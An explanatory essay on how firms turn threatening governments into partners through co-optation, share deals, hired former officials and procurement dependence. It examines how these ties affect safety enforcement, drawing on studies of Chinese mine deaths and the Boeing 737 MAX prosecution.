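# How firms turn hostile governments into partners, and what happens to product safety

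## How a firm can turn a hostile government into a partner

A government can ruin a company by banning its product, prosecuting it, capping its prices or putting a tariff on its imports. A company facing such a threat usually fights in court, lobbies, complies or leaves the market. Some have instead brought the government into the business. American cigarette makers settled lawsuits by the states in 1998 with yearly payments that rise and fall with cigarette sales. The chipmaker Intel issued the US government about a tenth of its shares in 2025, shortly after the president demanded that its chief executive resign. Drug companies have traded lower prices for relief from tariffs, and the video app TikTok offered US officials a say in governing its American operations. Defense ministries often depend on a single maker of a weapon.

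The government in such a deal often also regulates the firm's product, so the deal may change how strictly it regulates. Sociologists, economists and political scientists describe this kind of bargain in different terms and disagree about which side is using the other.

### Co-optation and capture

The sociologist Philip Selznick gave co-optation its standard meaning in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the US federal agency set up in 1933 to build dams and develop a poor river basin in the South. An organization co-opts outsiders when it takes them into its leadership or policy-making to avert a threat to its stability or existence. Local farm interests with allies in Congress posed such a threat to the Authority. It handed much of its agricultural program to the state agricultural colleges and, through them, to the better-off farmers of the American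 Farm Bureau Federation. The opposition faded, but the new partners then influenced the Authority's policies, and it retreated from keeping a wide belt of public land around its reservoirs. *Desperately Seeking Selznick*, a later test using five years of performance data from 500 organizations, supports the general point that partners in a public body's network can bias its work toward its more advantaged clients.

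In Selznick's Tennessee case, a government agency co-opted outsiders, and they gained influence over it. When a firm co-opts a government, the government can gain influence over the firm in the same way. A company that gives officials a board seat may calm them, but it may also have to do what they ask. Selznick distinguished formal co-optation, in which outsiders receive titles and public responsibility, from informal co-optation, in which they receive real power because they could already do damage. An advisory council is usually formal co-optation, and a veto over company decisions is usually informal.

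The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that the state is a "potential resource or threat" to every industry, and that industries usually acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit. They want subsidies, limits on new competitors, measures against substitute products and help fixing prices. His best evidence came from the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the early 1930s, when railroads were losing freight to the road. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where rail hauls were long (so trucks competed less with trains) and where roads were good. These factors accounted for about half of the variation between states for four-wheel trucks but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. In Texas and Louisiana, a limit that appeared to protect the roads protected the railroads. A truck could carry 14,000 pounds of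 cargo if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train.

Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture". The most careful definition came four decades later, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss. They say capture occurs when regulation, in law or in application, repeatedly moves away from the public interest and toward the regulated industry's interest, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". An industry that merely benefits from a rule has not captured the regulator. Capture is weak if the public still gains from having the regulation, and strong if the public would be better off with none or with a new system. Capture can loosen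 rules as easily as it can create them, and Carpenter and Moss call the loosening kind corrosive capture. This kind matters most for product safety because it results in feeble enforcement or none.

The idea that a company might prefer a compliant regulator to no regulator is much older. In 1892 the railroad lawyer Richard Olney, who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which supervised the railroads. He wrote that the wise course was "not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it". Scholars have long quoted the letter as proof of regulatory capture. Carpenter and Moss object that it proves only what one lawyer with a stake in the outcome expected.

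### When the government applies the pressure

In this literature, rent means income obtained through politics instead of ordinary trade. In rent seeking, a firm pays politicians to create such income for it. The law professor Fred McChesney thought that Stigler's followers had overlooked rent extraction, in which politicians threaten income that a firm already has and the firm pays them to leave it alone. McChesney (2002), in *"Pay to Play" Politics Examined*, compares rent seeking to a contract, which leaves both sides better off, and rent extraction to extortion.

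McChesney supposes that Congress considers a tax of one dollar on a six-pack of beer. Brewers would lose money because they would sell less and could not pass on the whole tax, so they will pay legislators any sum up to that loss to stop the bill. The tax would go to the treasury, but the payments go to the legislators' campaigns, so a politician may prefer the threat to the tax. American legislators call such proposals "milker bills" and "juice bills", among other names. McChesney also cites the Clinton administration's 1993 threat of price controls on health care, which brought a flood of contributions from the medical industry and never became law. According to a review from the Independent Institute, the tactic pays best when supply is inelastic, so that producers cannot easily cut output or move away. A firm that has built an expensive factory in the country is therefore an easier target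 than one that only leases an office.

Bargains of this type cost firms something even when they work. In *The Costs of Political Influence*, Desai and Olofsgård (2011) found this in firm-level data from developing countries, where firms both received favors from governments and did favors for them.

*Politicians and Firms* (1994), by the economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, models a politician who wants a firm to hire more workers than it needs, because the workers vote, and a manager who wants subsidies. The model separates control rights (who decides how many people to hire) from cash-flow rights (who receives the profits). When the state is entitled to part of the profits, the treasury bears the same share of the cost of the surplus workers through lost profit.

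If the politician and the manager can bribe each other freely, hiring and subsidies are the same no matter who owns or controls the firm. The two always settle on the plan that is best for them jointly, at the taxpayer's expense, and ownership affects only the size of the bribe. Without bribes, ownership matters. If the politician controls hiring, transferring the profits from the treasury to private owners increases surplus hiring, because the politician can then make the shareholders pay for it.

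The same logic applies when officials demand a safety device instead of surplus workers. If the firm is wholly private, its shareholders pay for the device, but if the state owns half of the firm, the treasury shares the cost and officials have less reason to demand it. Shleifer and Vishny treat such political demands as waste, so they welcome anything that weakens them, but weakening the demand for a safety device may lead to deaths. Their observation that state-owned firms are often the worst polluters, as in Russia, Romania and East Germany, supports this worry.

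### Why one deal allows two readings

Suppose a firm is worth 1,000, and a threatened ban would reduce its value to 600. The firm gives the government shares in exchange for dropping the ban, and is then worth 850. That is 250 more than it would be worth under the ban, so the deal looks like a purchase of forbearance, a regulator's decision to hold back when it could act. But the firm is also worth 150 less than before the threat, which makes the deal look like extortion.

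Both readings fit the same public facts, in which officials threaten a ban, the firm makes a transfer, and the officials withdraw the threat. The readings differ over whether officials would have imposed the ban on its merits if the firm had offered nothing, which outsiders cannot observe directly. If they would have, the firm bought its way out of the ban. If they made the threat to make the firm negotiate, they extracted a rent. McChesney makes the same point about campaign money, where observing a payment does not show which of the two happened. Mixed cases are probably common, because a health agency may sincerely want a ban that the finance ministry sees as a bargaining chip.

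For people who use the product, what happens to the safety measure matters more than what the deal is called. A government can drop a tariff threat unrelated to safety without making anyone less safe, but if it drops a well-founded recall, the hazard remains, no matter who opened the negotiations. In both cases the deal stays in force and changes what the government stands to lose from its next safety decision.

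### The enforcement condition

A rule of thumb makes that change visible. A government will impose a safety measure on a firm when

wH > sC + D

H is the harm the measure would avoid, and w is the weight officials give to that harm. C is the measure's cost to the firm, s is the share of that cost that falls on the state, and D is what the state loses if the firm stops supplying it. If the firm might stop but is not certain to, D is the loss multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-four chance of losing something worth 160 gives a D of 40.

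Take H = 100, w = 0.5, C = 200, s = 0.1 and D = 0. The left side is 50 and the right side is 20, so the state acts. A deal can reverse that decision by changing any of the terms that affect officials.

| Situation | wH | sC + D | Does the state act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 50 | 20 | Yes |
| The state bears more of the cost (s = 0.3) | 50 | 60 | No |
| The state depends on the supply (D = 40) | 50 | 60 | No |
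| Officials care less about the harm (w = 0.15) | 15 | 20 | No |
| Officials learn of only 30 of the 100 in harm | 15 | 20 | No |

In Shleifer and Vishny's model, s is the treasury's share of lost profit. Share ownership raises s, and so do taxes or settlement payments that track the firm's sales. But a 30 percent stake does not guarantee that s equals 0.3, because the inspectors may not be responsible for the budget, and Shleifer and Vishny assume that politicians feel a loss of public money less than a loss of their own.

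D rises with government purchasing, especially when the government buys from only one firm. In a 2022 ProMarket article, three economists trace the US baby formula shortage to exclusive government contracts that had made one producer dominant in each state. When a regulator closes such a producer's factory, stores run out of formula.

Firms can also raise D with no deal at all. In *Market Power Is Power*, Gratton and Lee (2026) describe a firm that sinks money into a technology that would be expensive to regulate later. If the firm has many customers and can pass the cost of a rule on to them, those customers will vote against the rule. Gratton and Lee's example is Uber, whose former head of public policy said it had "co-opted democracy itself" through its users. In their model, this power depends on the firm's market share and its markup over cost, and limits on lobbying do little to reduce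 it.

The weight w can fall in less obvious ways. Officials who work with a company for years may come to share its view of its problems, which Carpenter and Moss discuss as cultural capture. A minister who has announced a partnership on television has reasons not to want a recall. To learn about H, officials often rely on data that only the firm holds, so replacing inspections with the company's own reports can hide harm even if no one decides to ignore it.

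These terms change after the deal is signed. *Market Competition and Political Influence* (Callander, Foarta and Sugaya, 2022) models two competing firms and a self-interested policymaker over many periods. The policymaker can protect the leading firm from its rival and take a share of the extra profit. Market power and political power then reinforce each other, up to a point. A leader that got far enough ahead would no longer need protection, and the policymaker would lose her leverage and respond by letting the rival back in. The leader foresees this and stops investing just short of that point, so the market ends up with a protected monopoly and stagnant technology. The model contains no safety hazard, but the policymaker protects the leader with a minimum technology standard that only the leader can meet. A strict safety standard can work the same way, so one rule can both favor a firm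 and improve safety.

### Deals that raise safety

A government can also make a safety measure a condition of the deal. If the measure costs the firm 200 and the deal is worth 250 to it, the firm will accept and still come out 50 ahead, and officials won't have to impose the measure. Access to the firm's data can help as well. If officials knew of only 30 of the 100 in harm before the deal, they would not have acted, because they would have weighed the harm at 15 and the cost at 20. If the deal gives them a board seat and the full data but also raises the state's share of the cost to 0.2, they weigh the harm at 50 and the cost at 40. They then act, even though the state now has money at stake.

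The weak point comes later, when the firm breaks a condition and officials have to enforce it. They are then working under the new values of s and D, and with s at 0.3 they would again be weighing 50 against 60. A condition is easier to enforce if the government pays only after an independent test, because it can then withhold the money by doing nothing. It is harder to enforce if the remedy is to cancel a contract for something the government cannot buy elsewhere.

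Forbearance is sometimes the right choice. In the worked example, the measure costs 200 and avoids harm of 100, so if both figures are in dollars, it fails a cost-benefit test. The state still imposes it when s is 0.1, because others bear most of the cost. A larger state share makes officials count costs they had been ignoring. With D at zero, their decision matches the cost-benefit test when s equals w. When s exceeds w, the state can reject measures that pass the test. If H is 250, C is still 200, w is 0.5 and s is 0.7, the state compares 125 with 140 and declines the measure, even though it avoids more harm than it costs. This is why Carpenter and Moss insist that anyone who alleges capture must first state, in a form that others could refute, what the public interest required.

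### The attribution problem

If a firm makes a deal and its product later becomes safer or more dangerous, the deal may have had nothing to do with the change.

Firms that make deals tend to be larger and harder to replace than firms that don't, so D may have been high before the deal, and the government might have held back without one. Some firms negotiate after a disaster. Their safety records will often improve over the next few years simply because the disaster year was unusually bad, and people will credit the deal. Safety also changes for reasons unrelated to deals, such as better technology, new medical knowledge or changing habits. For example, American smoking rates had been falling for three decades when the cigarette makers settled with the states.

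A simple before-and-after count can mislead without a comparison. Suppose deaths per million users of a product fall from 10 to 8 after its maker signs a deal. Over the same years, deaths per million users of a rival product, whose maker faced the same threat but signed nothing, fall from 10 to 6. The first product became safer after the deal, but its death rate was still two per million higher than expected from the rival's record. Attributing that gap to the deal assumes that the two products followed the same path in earlier years, which a researcher can check, and that nothing else happened to only one of them, which is harder to rule out.

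A convincing study needs firms that faced a similar threat without making a deal, and several years of data from before the threat. It also needs a measure of harm that the deal cannot distort. Deaths are a better measure than fines or company reports, because a friendlier regulator will issue fewer fines whether or not the product has become safer. The best evidence comes from changes in the relationship that the firm did not choose, such as the sudden death of an official it had ties to.

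Researchers also need some evidence of the mechanism, such as inspections that officials postponed or a safety rule that they shelved after the signing. Carpenter and Moss ask for proof that policy shifted away from the public interest and that the industry's own efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of that shift. Few cases meet this standard. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, comes closest. By Stigler's account, it had not let in a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Even in this case, Carpenter and Moss write, proof that the industry's efforts caused the outcome remains elusive.

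Deals between a government and a single firm are even harder to study, because the firm often has no rival to compare it with. The argument then has to rest mostly on dates and documents that show what officials knew about the hazard, what they had planned to do about it, and what they did once the deal was in force.

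## Personal ties to officials and safety enforcement: the statistical evidence

A company can build ties to the government by hiring a former senior official. This is the simplest of the arrangements and the one whose safety results economists have measured best. Because former officials join and leave companies, researchers can compare deaths at the same company when it employs one and when it doesn't.

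### Former officials and deaths at work

Fisman and Wang (2015), in *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, followed 276 publicly traded Chinese companies in mining, oil, chemicals, metals and construction from 2008 to 2013. They count a company as connected if its chairman, chief executive or one of their deputies had been mayor or vice-mayor of the company's home city, or had held a provincial or central government post of at least that rank, because lower-ranking officials would not necessarily outrank safety inspectors. The former official also had to be in the company post at the end of the previous year, before any accident the study counts. Only about 130 of the 1,475 company-years count as connected.

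Fisman and Wang took the death counts from companies' own disclosures, which they checked against government accident records, and from a housing ministry database for construction. The counts start in 2008 because tougher penalties for concealment took effect then. The share of companies reporting at least one death rose eightfold in one year, which suggests that the earlier figures left out many deaths.

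Connected companies had 0.084 worker deaths per 1,000 employees each year, and other companies had 0.024. These raw figures exaggerate the difference, because connected companies had about 63,000 employees on average and the others 9,000, and because construction and coal mining companies hired former officials more often than companies in other industries. When Fisman and Wang control for sales, industry, province, year, profitability and state ownership, connected companies still have about 0.05 more deaths per 1,000 workers each year, which makes their death rate three times that of the others. In a company with 10,000 workers, that is about one extra death every two years.

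A more demanding test looks within companies that gained or lost a former official during the period. Their connected and unconnected years were similar, with about 22,000 employees in each. The death rate was 0.039 per 1,000 in years without a former official and 0.099 in years with one. The estimated difference is 0.063 when each company is compared only with itself. Fisman and Wang's preferred estimate, for both the full sample and this smaller group, is that the death rate is two to three times as high at connected companies.

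### Fewer reported violations, more deaths

Death rates alone cannot show whether inspectors went easy on connected companies, so Fisman and Wang searched the Chinese press for reports of major safety violations, which companies do not have to disclose. They also collected data on pollution fines from a Beijing environmental group. The figures below cover the companies that gained or lost a former official.

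| Share of company-years with | Not connected | Connected |
|---|---|---|
| A reported safety violation, in years without deaths | 4.6% | 0% |
| A reported safety violation, in years with deaths | 16.0% | 15.8% |
| A pollution fine | 17.1% | 7.1% |

In years without deaths, politically connected companies had fewer reported safety violations than other companies, which could mean either safer workplaces or laxer inspection. Connected companies had more worker deaths, so laxer inspection is the better explanation. If officials had instead been protecting these companies after accidents, the gap would appear in years with deaths, but in those years the two groups had almost identical violation rates. Fisman and Wang conclude that ties let a company skip precautions before an accident but no longer help once someone dies.

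In the 30 trading days after a fatal accident, the shares of connected companies fell about 9 percent relative to those of unconnected ones, and the extra profit that connected companies usually earned disappeared the following year. The former officials at these companies often left, but in 19 of 26 such cases they took senior jobs at other companies, so running a dangerous workplace evidently did little harm to their careers.

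The evidence on violations is weaker than the evidence on deaths. The percentages imply eight reported violations in about 173 company-years without political ties and none in about 64 with them. At the unconnected rate, the connected companies would have had about three. If ties made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in nine. The reports also come from newspapers, and connected companies might be keeping reporters away rather than inspectors. The data on pollution fines help with this problem, but the gap in fines also weakens once Fisman and Wang control for industry and province.

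Fisman and Wang consider three other explanations for the higher reported death rate at connected companies. Connected companies might hide fewer deaths, but they had far more accidents that killed three or more people, which are difficult to hide. Former officials might be bad managers, but their companies were more profitable. The third explanation is harder to dismiss. A company about to take on dangerous work may hire a former vice-mayor to get the licenses, in which case the work, not the hire, would cause the deaths. Fisman and Wang answer that investors would then be less surprised by an accident at a connected company, but its shares fell further than those of other companies. This assumes that investors knew why the company had made the hire. Fisman and Wang warn against treating their results as proof that connections cause deaths.

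### Tying promotion to safety

The study also tests a remedy. In 2004 China's central government began setting each province a ceiling for accidental deaths. Provinces then began adopting "no safety, no promotion" rules, which blocked the promotion of safety regulators and other local officials who missed their targets. By mid-2014, 20 of the 31 provinces had such a rule.

Fisman and Wang's model explains why a promotion rule tied to safety might matter most at connected companies. Suppose that inspecting an ordinary company takes an official 10 units of effort and trouble, and inspecting one run by a former vice-mayor takes 30. If ignoring an unsafe company does 20 units of expected damage to the official's career, the official inspects the ordinary company and leaves the connected one alone. If a promotion rule raises that damage to 40, the official inspects both. The rule changes little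 for the ordinary company, which already faced inspections, but the connected company now faces them for the first time. In the enforcement condition, the rule raises w, the weight that officials give to harm.

In provinces that adopted a rule during the study, the death rate at connected companies fell from 0.166 to 0.027 per 1,000 workers, while at unconnected companies it fell from 0.025 to 0.017. Deaths were falling everywhere in these years, so the drop at unconnected companies roughly indicates what would have happened without the rule. In the full regression, the rule eliminates almost all of the effect of having a former official. However, provinces chose when to adopt a rule, and those with large coal industries were more likely to adopt one. The death rates for connected companies also come from only a fraction of the roughly 130 connected company-years.

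Connected companies may have shifted their influence to pollution enforcement. In provinces with a promotion rule, their rate of pollution fines was about 15 percentage points lower than that of other companies, while provinces without one had no such gap. The result is no longer statistically significant when each company is compared only with itself, but it suggests a weakness in any remedy that rewards officials for reducing one hazard, because companies can still use their influence on hazards the reward doesn't cover.

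Officials can also manipulate the number of deaths they report. *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang 2017) found a sharp break in reported deaths at the ceiling in every category of accident, which suggests manipulation. According to the economics blog Econlife, suspiciously many deaths fell on the eighth day after an accident, when the official count covered only the first seven. Even so, accidental deaths declined more in provinces that also gave their municipal officials safety incentives. Part of the decline was probably real and part due to misreporting, but the reported totals don't show how much of each. Fisman and Wang had used severe accidents to check the link between connections and deaths, but they did not repeat that check for the promotion rules.

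Shanxi, the center of China's coal industry, adopted its promotion rule in January 2008. On May 22, 2026, a gas explosion at the Liushenyu mine there killed 82 people, and authorities soon placed three officials of the county's emergency management bureau under investigation, including the head of its enforcement team, according to Global Times' *Three local emergency management officials placed under investigation* (2026). The county's Communist Party chief, also under investigation, had inspected the mine a few months before the explosion, as Zhang (2026) reports in *In China's coal country, party chief called to account*. An investigation does not prove that anyone protected the mine, and a single disaster is weak evidence about averages. But the promotion rule did not prevent this one, and the heavy enforcement came after the deaths.

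### Who the inspectors answer to

Officials can have ties to firms without any hiring, and Jia and Nie (2017), in *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths*, measure such ties by the regulator's birthplace. In March 1998 China's central government handed its 94 key state coal mines to the provinces, along with the taxes from the mines and responsibility for supervising their safety. In February 2001 it took back the supervision but left the provinces running the mines. Each province had a vice-governor in charge of industrial safety, and about 43 percent of these vice-governors had been born in the province they governed. Jia and Nie assume that natives found it easier to strike illegal bargains with local mine managers, since such bargains depend on trust.

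Jia and Nie's 2011 draft covers 22 provinces from 1995 to 2005. The average was about 2.5 deaths per million tons of coal, and provincial control raised the rate by roughly half that amount. During the three years of provincial control, 1998 to 2000, the average was 3.3, and provinces with a native vice-governor had about four more deaths per million tons than the others. Having a native vice-governor made a significant difference in each of those years, but none before or after.

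Neither the mines nor the provinces chose this change, so it is better evidence than a company's decision to hire. But it reached every province at once, so something else that happened in 1998 could explain the general rise in deaths. The contrast between native and outside vice-governors is more convincing, because another cause would have to affect only the provinces with native vice-governors, and only in those three years. With only 22 provinces, the estimates are imprecise, and they are only marginally significant under the most cautious method of calculating standard errors.

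The 2001 reversal suggests a second remedy, which is to move inspectors away from the officials who profit from a mine. This may work without changing who runs the mine. The provinces still ran the mines after the reversal, but the inspectors answered to Beijing, and the extra deaths under native vice-governors disappeared. Jia and Nie do not know exactly why the central government took supervision back, and it may have tightened other things at the same time.

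### Evidence from democracies

China's officials face no competitive elections and the state controls the press, so the pattern might be weaker elsewhere. Studies of democracies tend to examine either how political influence affects inspections or how inspections affect injuries, but not both.

In *Flexing Muscle*, Gordon and Hafer (2005) matched the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspection data for 63 privately operated American nuclear plants with the political spending of their parent companies. They argue that a company that spends heavily signals to the regulator that it is willing to fight an unwelcome decision in Congress or elsewhere, so the regulator expects more trouble from inspecting it. Their model predicts that big donors will comply less with the rules than small ones and still receive less monitoring, and the data strongly support this. They found weaker support for a second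 prediction, that companies with publicly visible problems cut their political spending. The mechanism doesn't require anyone to have worked for the government or taken a bribe, and the study measures compliance rather than accidents.

ProPublica reports that the Commission's inspector general found that a delay the agency had allowed at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio was due in large part to a wish to save the owner money. The chairman disputed this and said that the agency had adequate technical grounds. If the inspector general was right, concern about C, the cost to the firm, was enough to hold the regulator back. Researchers also disagree about whether companies gain much from political contributions. *Power Play*, a study of American electric utilities and their state regulators, contrasts critics who think contributions influence policy with skeptics who think companies get nothing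 for them.

Something close to an experiment in California tested whether inspections prevent injuries. The state's workplace safety agency picks some companies in dangerous industries for inspection at random. The business scholar Michael Toffel and economists at Boston University and the University of California, Berkeley, compared 409 companies that had such an inspection between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar companies that had none. Over the next four years the inspected companies had 9.4 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower injury compensation costs, with no effect on jobs, sales or survival, according to *The evidence is in*, an article on the study. So skipping an inspection does lead to more injuries, though this reduction is far smaller than the gaps in the Chinese data. Chinese companies may have had more precautions to skip, or the Chinese estimates may partly reflect that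 more dangerous companies were more likely to hire officials.

More recent work on former officials has mostly studied financial gains. *How firms, bureaucrats, and ministries benefit from the revolving door* (2025) uses evidence from Japan to examine what firms gain from hiring ex-bureaucrats, and describes earlier research on such ties as fragmented, usually limited to one agency or industry. It covers the benefits to the parties but not the effects on safety.

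### From workplaces to products

All of these safety measures concern workplaces and industrial plants. A mine explosion kills people in one place on a known date, and in China that was enough to end a company's protection. A drug that slightly raises the risk of heart attacks harms patients one at a time, and some of them would have had heart attacks anyway. If protection lasts until the harm becomes obvious, it could last much longer for a product like that. But consumers, unlike miners, can often switch to a rival's product, and they may do so before the regulator acts.

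The companies in these studies also sought out officials in the ordinary course of business, when they faced no threat of a ban or prosecution. A government that has just threatened a company is already watching it and has usually made a public case against it, which should make quiet neglect harder at first. The former vice-mayor changes only the official's incentives, by affecting how much trouble an inspection brings and how much attention the hazard gets. The state loses no more than before if the inspector closes the plant, unless it also buys what the plant makes.

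## Procurement: when the government depends on the firm as a supplier

A firm that wins government contracts raises D, the state's loss if supply stops. This usually happens gradually. A company in trouble with one agency sells a product to another, which trains its staff to use it and plans around it while rival suppliers lose interest. By the time the company next breaks a rule, a heavy penalty would also hurt the agency that buys from it.

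### Why a large buyer can have little leverage

In *Private Profits and Public Business* (2025), the law professors Kovvali and Macey call this problem holdup. One party to a deal commits itself too deeply to leave, and the other then demands better terms. Their textbook example is General Motors, which designed its cars around parts from one supplier and had to put up with new demands until it bought the supplier.

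The US government is the only buyer of most advanced American weapons, but its bargaining power is limited because it has few sellers to choose from. This is partly its own doing. In 1993 Pentagon officials told defense contractors that they would have to merge now that the Cold War was over, and 51 companies became five. In 2021 those five received more than $100 billion in defense contracts, including $23.6 billion for Boeing. Once a contractor has started work on a fighter or a destroyer, its experience does not transfer easily to a competitor. The Pentagon also wants spare factory capacity in case of war, which gives it a reason not to drive any contractor out of the business.

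Many of these contracts are "cost-plus", meaning the state repays the contractor's expenses and adds a fee. The state therefore pays for most safety improvements, so s, its share of their cost, is also high. If an improvement costs 200 and the contract repays 90 percent, the state pays 180.

Kovvali and Macey's best safety examples come from electric utilities, which have similar leverage over their regulators. After coal ash from Duke Energy's plants polluted local water, North Carolina let the company recover much of the cleanup cost from its customers. Pacific Gas & Electric pleaded guilty to involuntary manslaughter over deadly California wildfires, but its old shareholders kept part of the company when it came out of bankruptcy. A harsher outcome might have raised the utility's borrowing costs, and customers would have paid for that too.

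Officials gave way in these cases, and the article does not count the cases in which they held firm. Kovvali and Macey also concede in a footnote that a government can hold up a contractor. Boeing received 37 percent of its 2023 revenue from US government contracts, according to Fortune (2024), so it had a lot to lose from a dispute with Washington.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both cases, flight software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. Boeing later admitted that its employees had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) group that decides how much training pilots need for a new model. That group had based its decision on incomplete and inaccurate information about MCAS.

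The FAA depended on Boeing well before these events. It lets approved manufacturers do some certification work on its behalf, through a unit inside the company that represents the agency. This saves the government from hiring thousands of engineers, but it also makes the agency reliant on what the company tells it. This dependence is separate from the government's need for Boeing's fighters and bombers, and any account of Boeing's treatment needs to distinguish the two.

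In January 2021, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and agreed the same day to postpone the prosecution. Under this deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors would drop the charge if Boeing complied with the terms for three years, including building a program to prevent fraud. Boeing agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion. This included $1.77 billion for airlines that had bought the 737 MAX, $500 million for the families of people killed in the plane's two crashes, and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million, less than a tenth of the total.

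On January 5, 2024, two days before the agreement's three-year term ended, a panel covering an unused door blew out of a nearly new MAX flown by Alaska Airlines. Nobody died. In May the U.S. Department of Justice declared that Boeing had breached the agreement. The department attached its reasons to its *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025). Boeing's own risk assessments from 2021 to 2023 had found that work done out of order could produce an unairworthy plane, but senior executives gave priority to moving aircraft through the factory. Anti-fraud staff took no part in those assessments, even though Boeing relied on the factory's records when it certified to the FAA that a plane was fit to fly.

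Boeing agreed in July 2024 to plead guilty to a conspiracy charge. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea that December, in part because it would have let Boeing veto the government's choice of an independent monitor. The Justice Department then negotiated a much milder deal. In the non-prosecution agreement of May 2025, the department agreed to drop the charge, and Boeing admitted the conspiracy and accepted two years of obligations.

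Prosecutors valued the agreement at more than $1.1 billion, including a new penalty of $243.6 million, $444.5 million for the families and $455 million that Boeing must invest in compliance, quality and safety. The last sum overstates the new commitment, because it counts spending from July 2024, ten months before the agreement was signed. Instead of a monitor, Boeing hires a compliance consultant of its own choosing, who reports to the government.

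### The reasons given and the objections to them

In its *Government Status Report and Consent Motion to Continue the Motions in Limine* (2025), the U.S. Department of Justice argued that the agreement secured money and reforms at once, whereas a trial might end in acquittal. It said Boeing had improved its compliance program. It also saw less need for a monitor because the FAA had placed many full-time inspectors in Boeing's main factories since the Alaska accident. Relatives of more than 110 of the dead supported the agreement, favored some settlement before trial or did not object. Some wrote that they wanted the case to be over.

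Other families fought the agreement. Their lawyers, Burns, Nicholson and colleagues (2025), pointed out in *Objection and Memorandum of Recognized Crime Victims' Representatives* that the government had bound itself not to prosecute even if the judge refused to dismiss the charge. They also argued that the deadline for bringing the conspiracy charge had already passed, so the government could not revive it if Boeing broke its promises. The agreement extends the deadline only for charges that were still in time when the parties signed. If the families were right that the deadline had passed, the government had given up its main means of enforcing the deal.

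O'Connor agreed with much of this. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), he called the department's worry about losing at trial "unserious", since Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a confession covering every element of the crime. The department had cited a jury's acquittal of a Boeing technical pilot, but the pilot had argued that he was the company's scapegoat. O'Connor also found that the agreement failed to secure the accountability needed to keep the flying public safe. He still dismissed the case in November 2025, because a judge in his position may refuse only if prosecutors act in bad faith or offer no real reasons. An appeals court denied the families' petitions in March 2026 and refused to rehear them in May, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.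 The court held that the victims' rights law gave it no power to review the merits of the dismissal.

### Debarment and its waivers

Boeing could have lost its federal business if convicted. An agency can debar a contractor, barring it from new contracts across the government, usually for up to three years, or suspend it during an investigation. The legal test is whether the contractor is honest and competent enough to be trusted with public work now. A former official explains in *Felon Or Not, Boeing's Federal Contracting Fortune Seems Secure* that a conviction does not automatically lead to debarment. Agencies can also waive an exclusion when they need the supplier.

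In July 2003 the Air Force suspended three Boeing rocket units because employees had obtained documents from Lockheed Martin, a rival, during a competition to launch military satellites. According to Jablonski's *Air Force lifts Boeing suspension*, the suspension lasted 20 months, the longest for any major defense contractor. The Air Force also cut Boeing's launches under an existing contract from 19 to 12 and gave more launches to Lockheed Martin, Universe Today reported.

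But it waived the suspension in August 2003 to extend a contract for launching navigation satellites, and again weeks later to let Boeing launch a spy satellite. The Seattle Times' *Boeing snares Air Force deal despite ongoing suspension* (2003) suggests a reason for the second waiver. Lockheed Martin had no suitable West Coast launch pad, and the $220 million pad that the Air Force was helping it build would not be ready in time. So the Air Force punished Boeing only where it had another supplier. Helping to pay for the pad was sensible, since a second supplier lowers D. But the Pentagon then backed a joint venture that merged the two companies' launch businesses and, according to Kovvali and Macey, had a monopoly on heavy launches from 2005 to 2016.

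When Boeing paid $615 million in 2006 to settle the document case and other charges, the Air Force let it keep competing for contracts, citing a "compelling national interest". The offense had nothing to do with safety, but later prosecutors could infer from the episode how the Pentagon would probably react to a conviction. Fortune's *Boeing's guilty plea to criminal charge means it now needs a Pentagon* (2024) reported that, soon after the 2024 plea deal, Boeing was talking to the Pentagon about keeping its contracts. The Columbia law professor John Coffee said in The Seattle Times' *Why US government may still do business with Boeing* (2024) that the statute barring convicted defense contractors was "a hopeless dead end" in this case.

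### Did defense dependence save Boeing from prosecution?

On March 21, 2025, President Trump announced that Boeing would build the F-47, the Air Force's next fighter, under a development contract worth more than $20 billion. Two months later, the Justice Department agreed to drop its criminal charge against Boeing, and the timing raises the suspicion that the two decisions were connected. Experts told Fortune (2025) that the dismissal spared Boeing a conviction that could have jeopardized its standing as a federal contractor.

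The pattern of leniency also partly fits the idea that governments are more lenient toward firms they depend on as suppliers. The FAA, which does not buy fighters, grounded the MAX for 20 months and later limited how many Boeing could build. The Justice Department, whose prosecution could have disrupted military supply, was more lenient.

Other facts fit the procurement explanation less well. The Pentagon already depended heavily on Boeing in July 2024, and prosecutors still insisted on a guilty plea. O'Connor rejected that plea because its terms were too weak. The F-47 award came between the plea and the 2025 agreement, but so did a new administration and, eleven days before the department announced the deal, new guidance on when companies need monitors. Boeing's exports also mattered to the White House, and Qatar Airways had ordered up to 210 of its airliners during the president's visit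 that month. Neither the department's status report nor the agreement's list of considerations mentions defense contracts.

The waivers weaken the theory further, because they reduce what the state loses from a conviction. In the earlier example, officials weigh the harm at 50 and the state's share of the cost at 20. Suppose the state would also lose 160 if it lost Boeing's weapons. If a conviction were certain to cut off supply, the state would compare 50 with 180 and hold back. With a nine-in-ten chance of a waiver, the expected loss, D, falls to 16, so the state would compare 50 with 36 and have reason to prosecute. A department that expected a waiver therefore had little military reason to spare Boeing a conviction.

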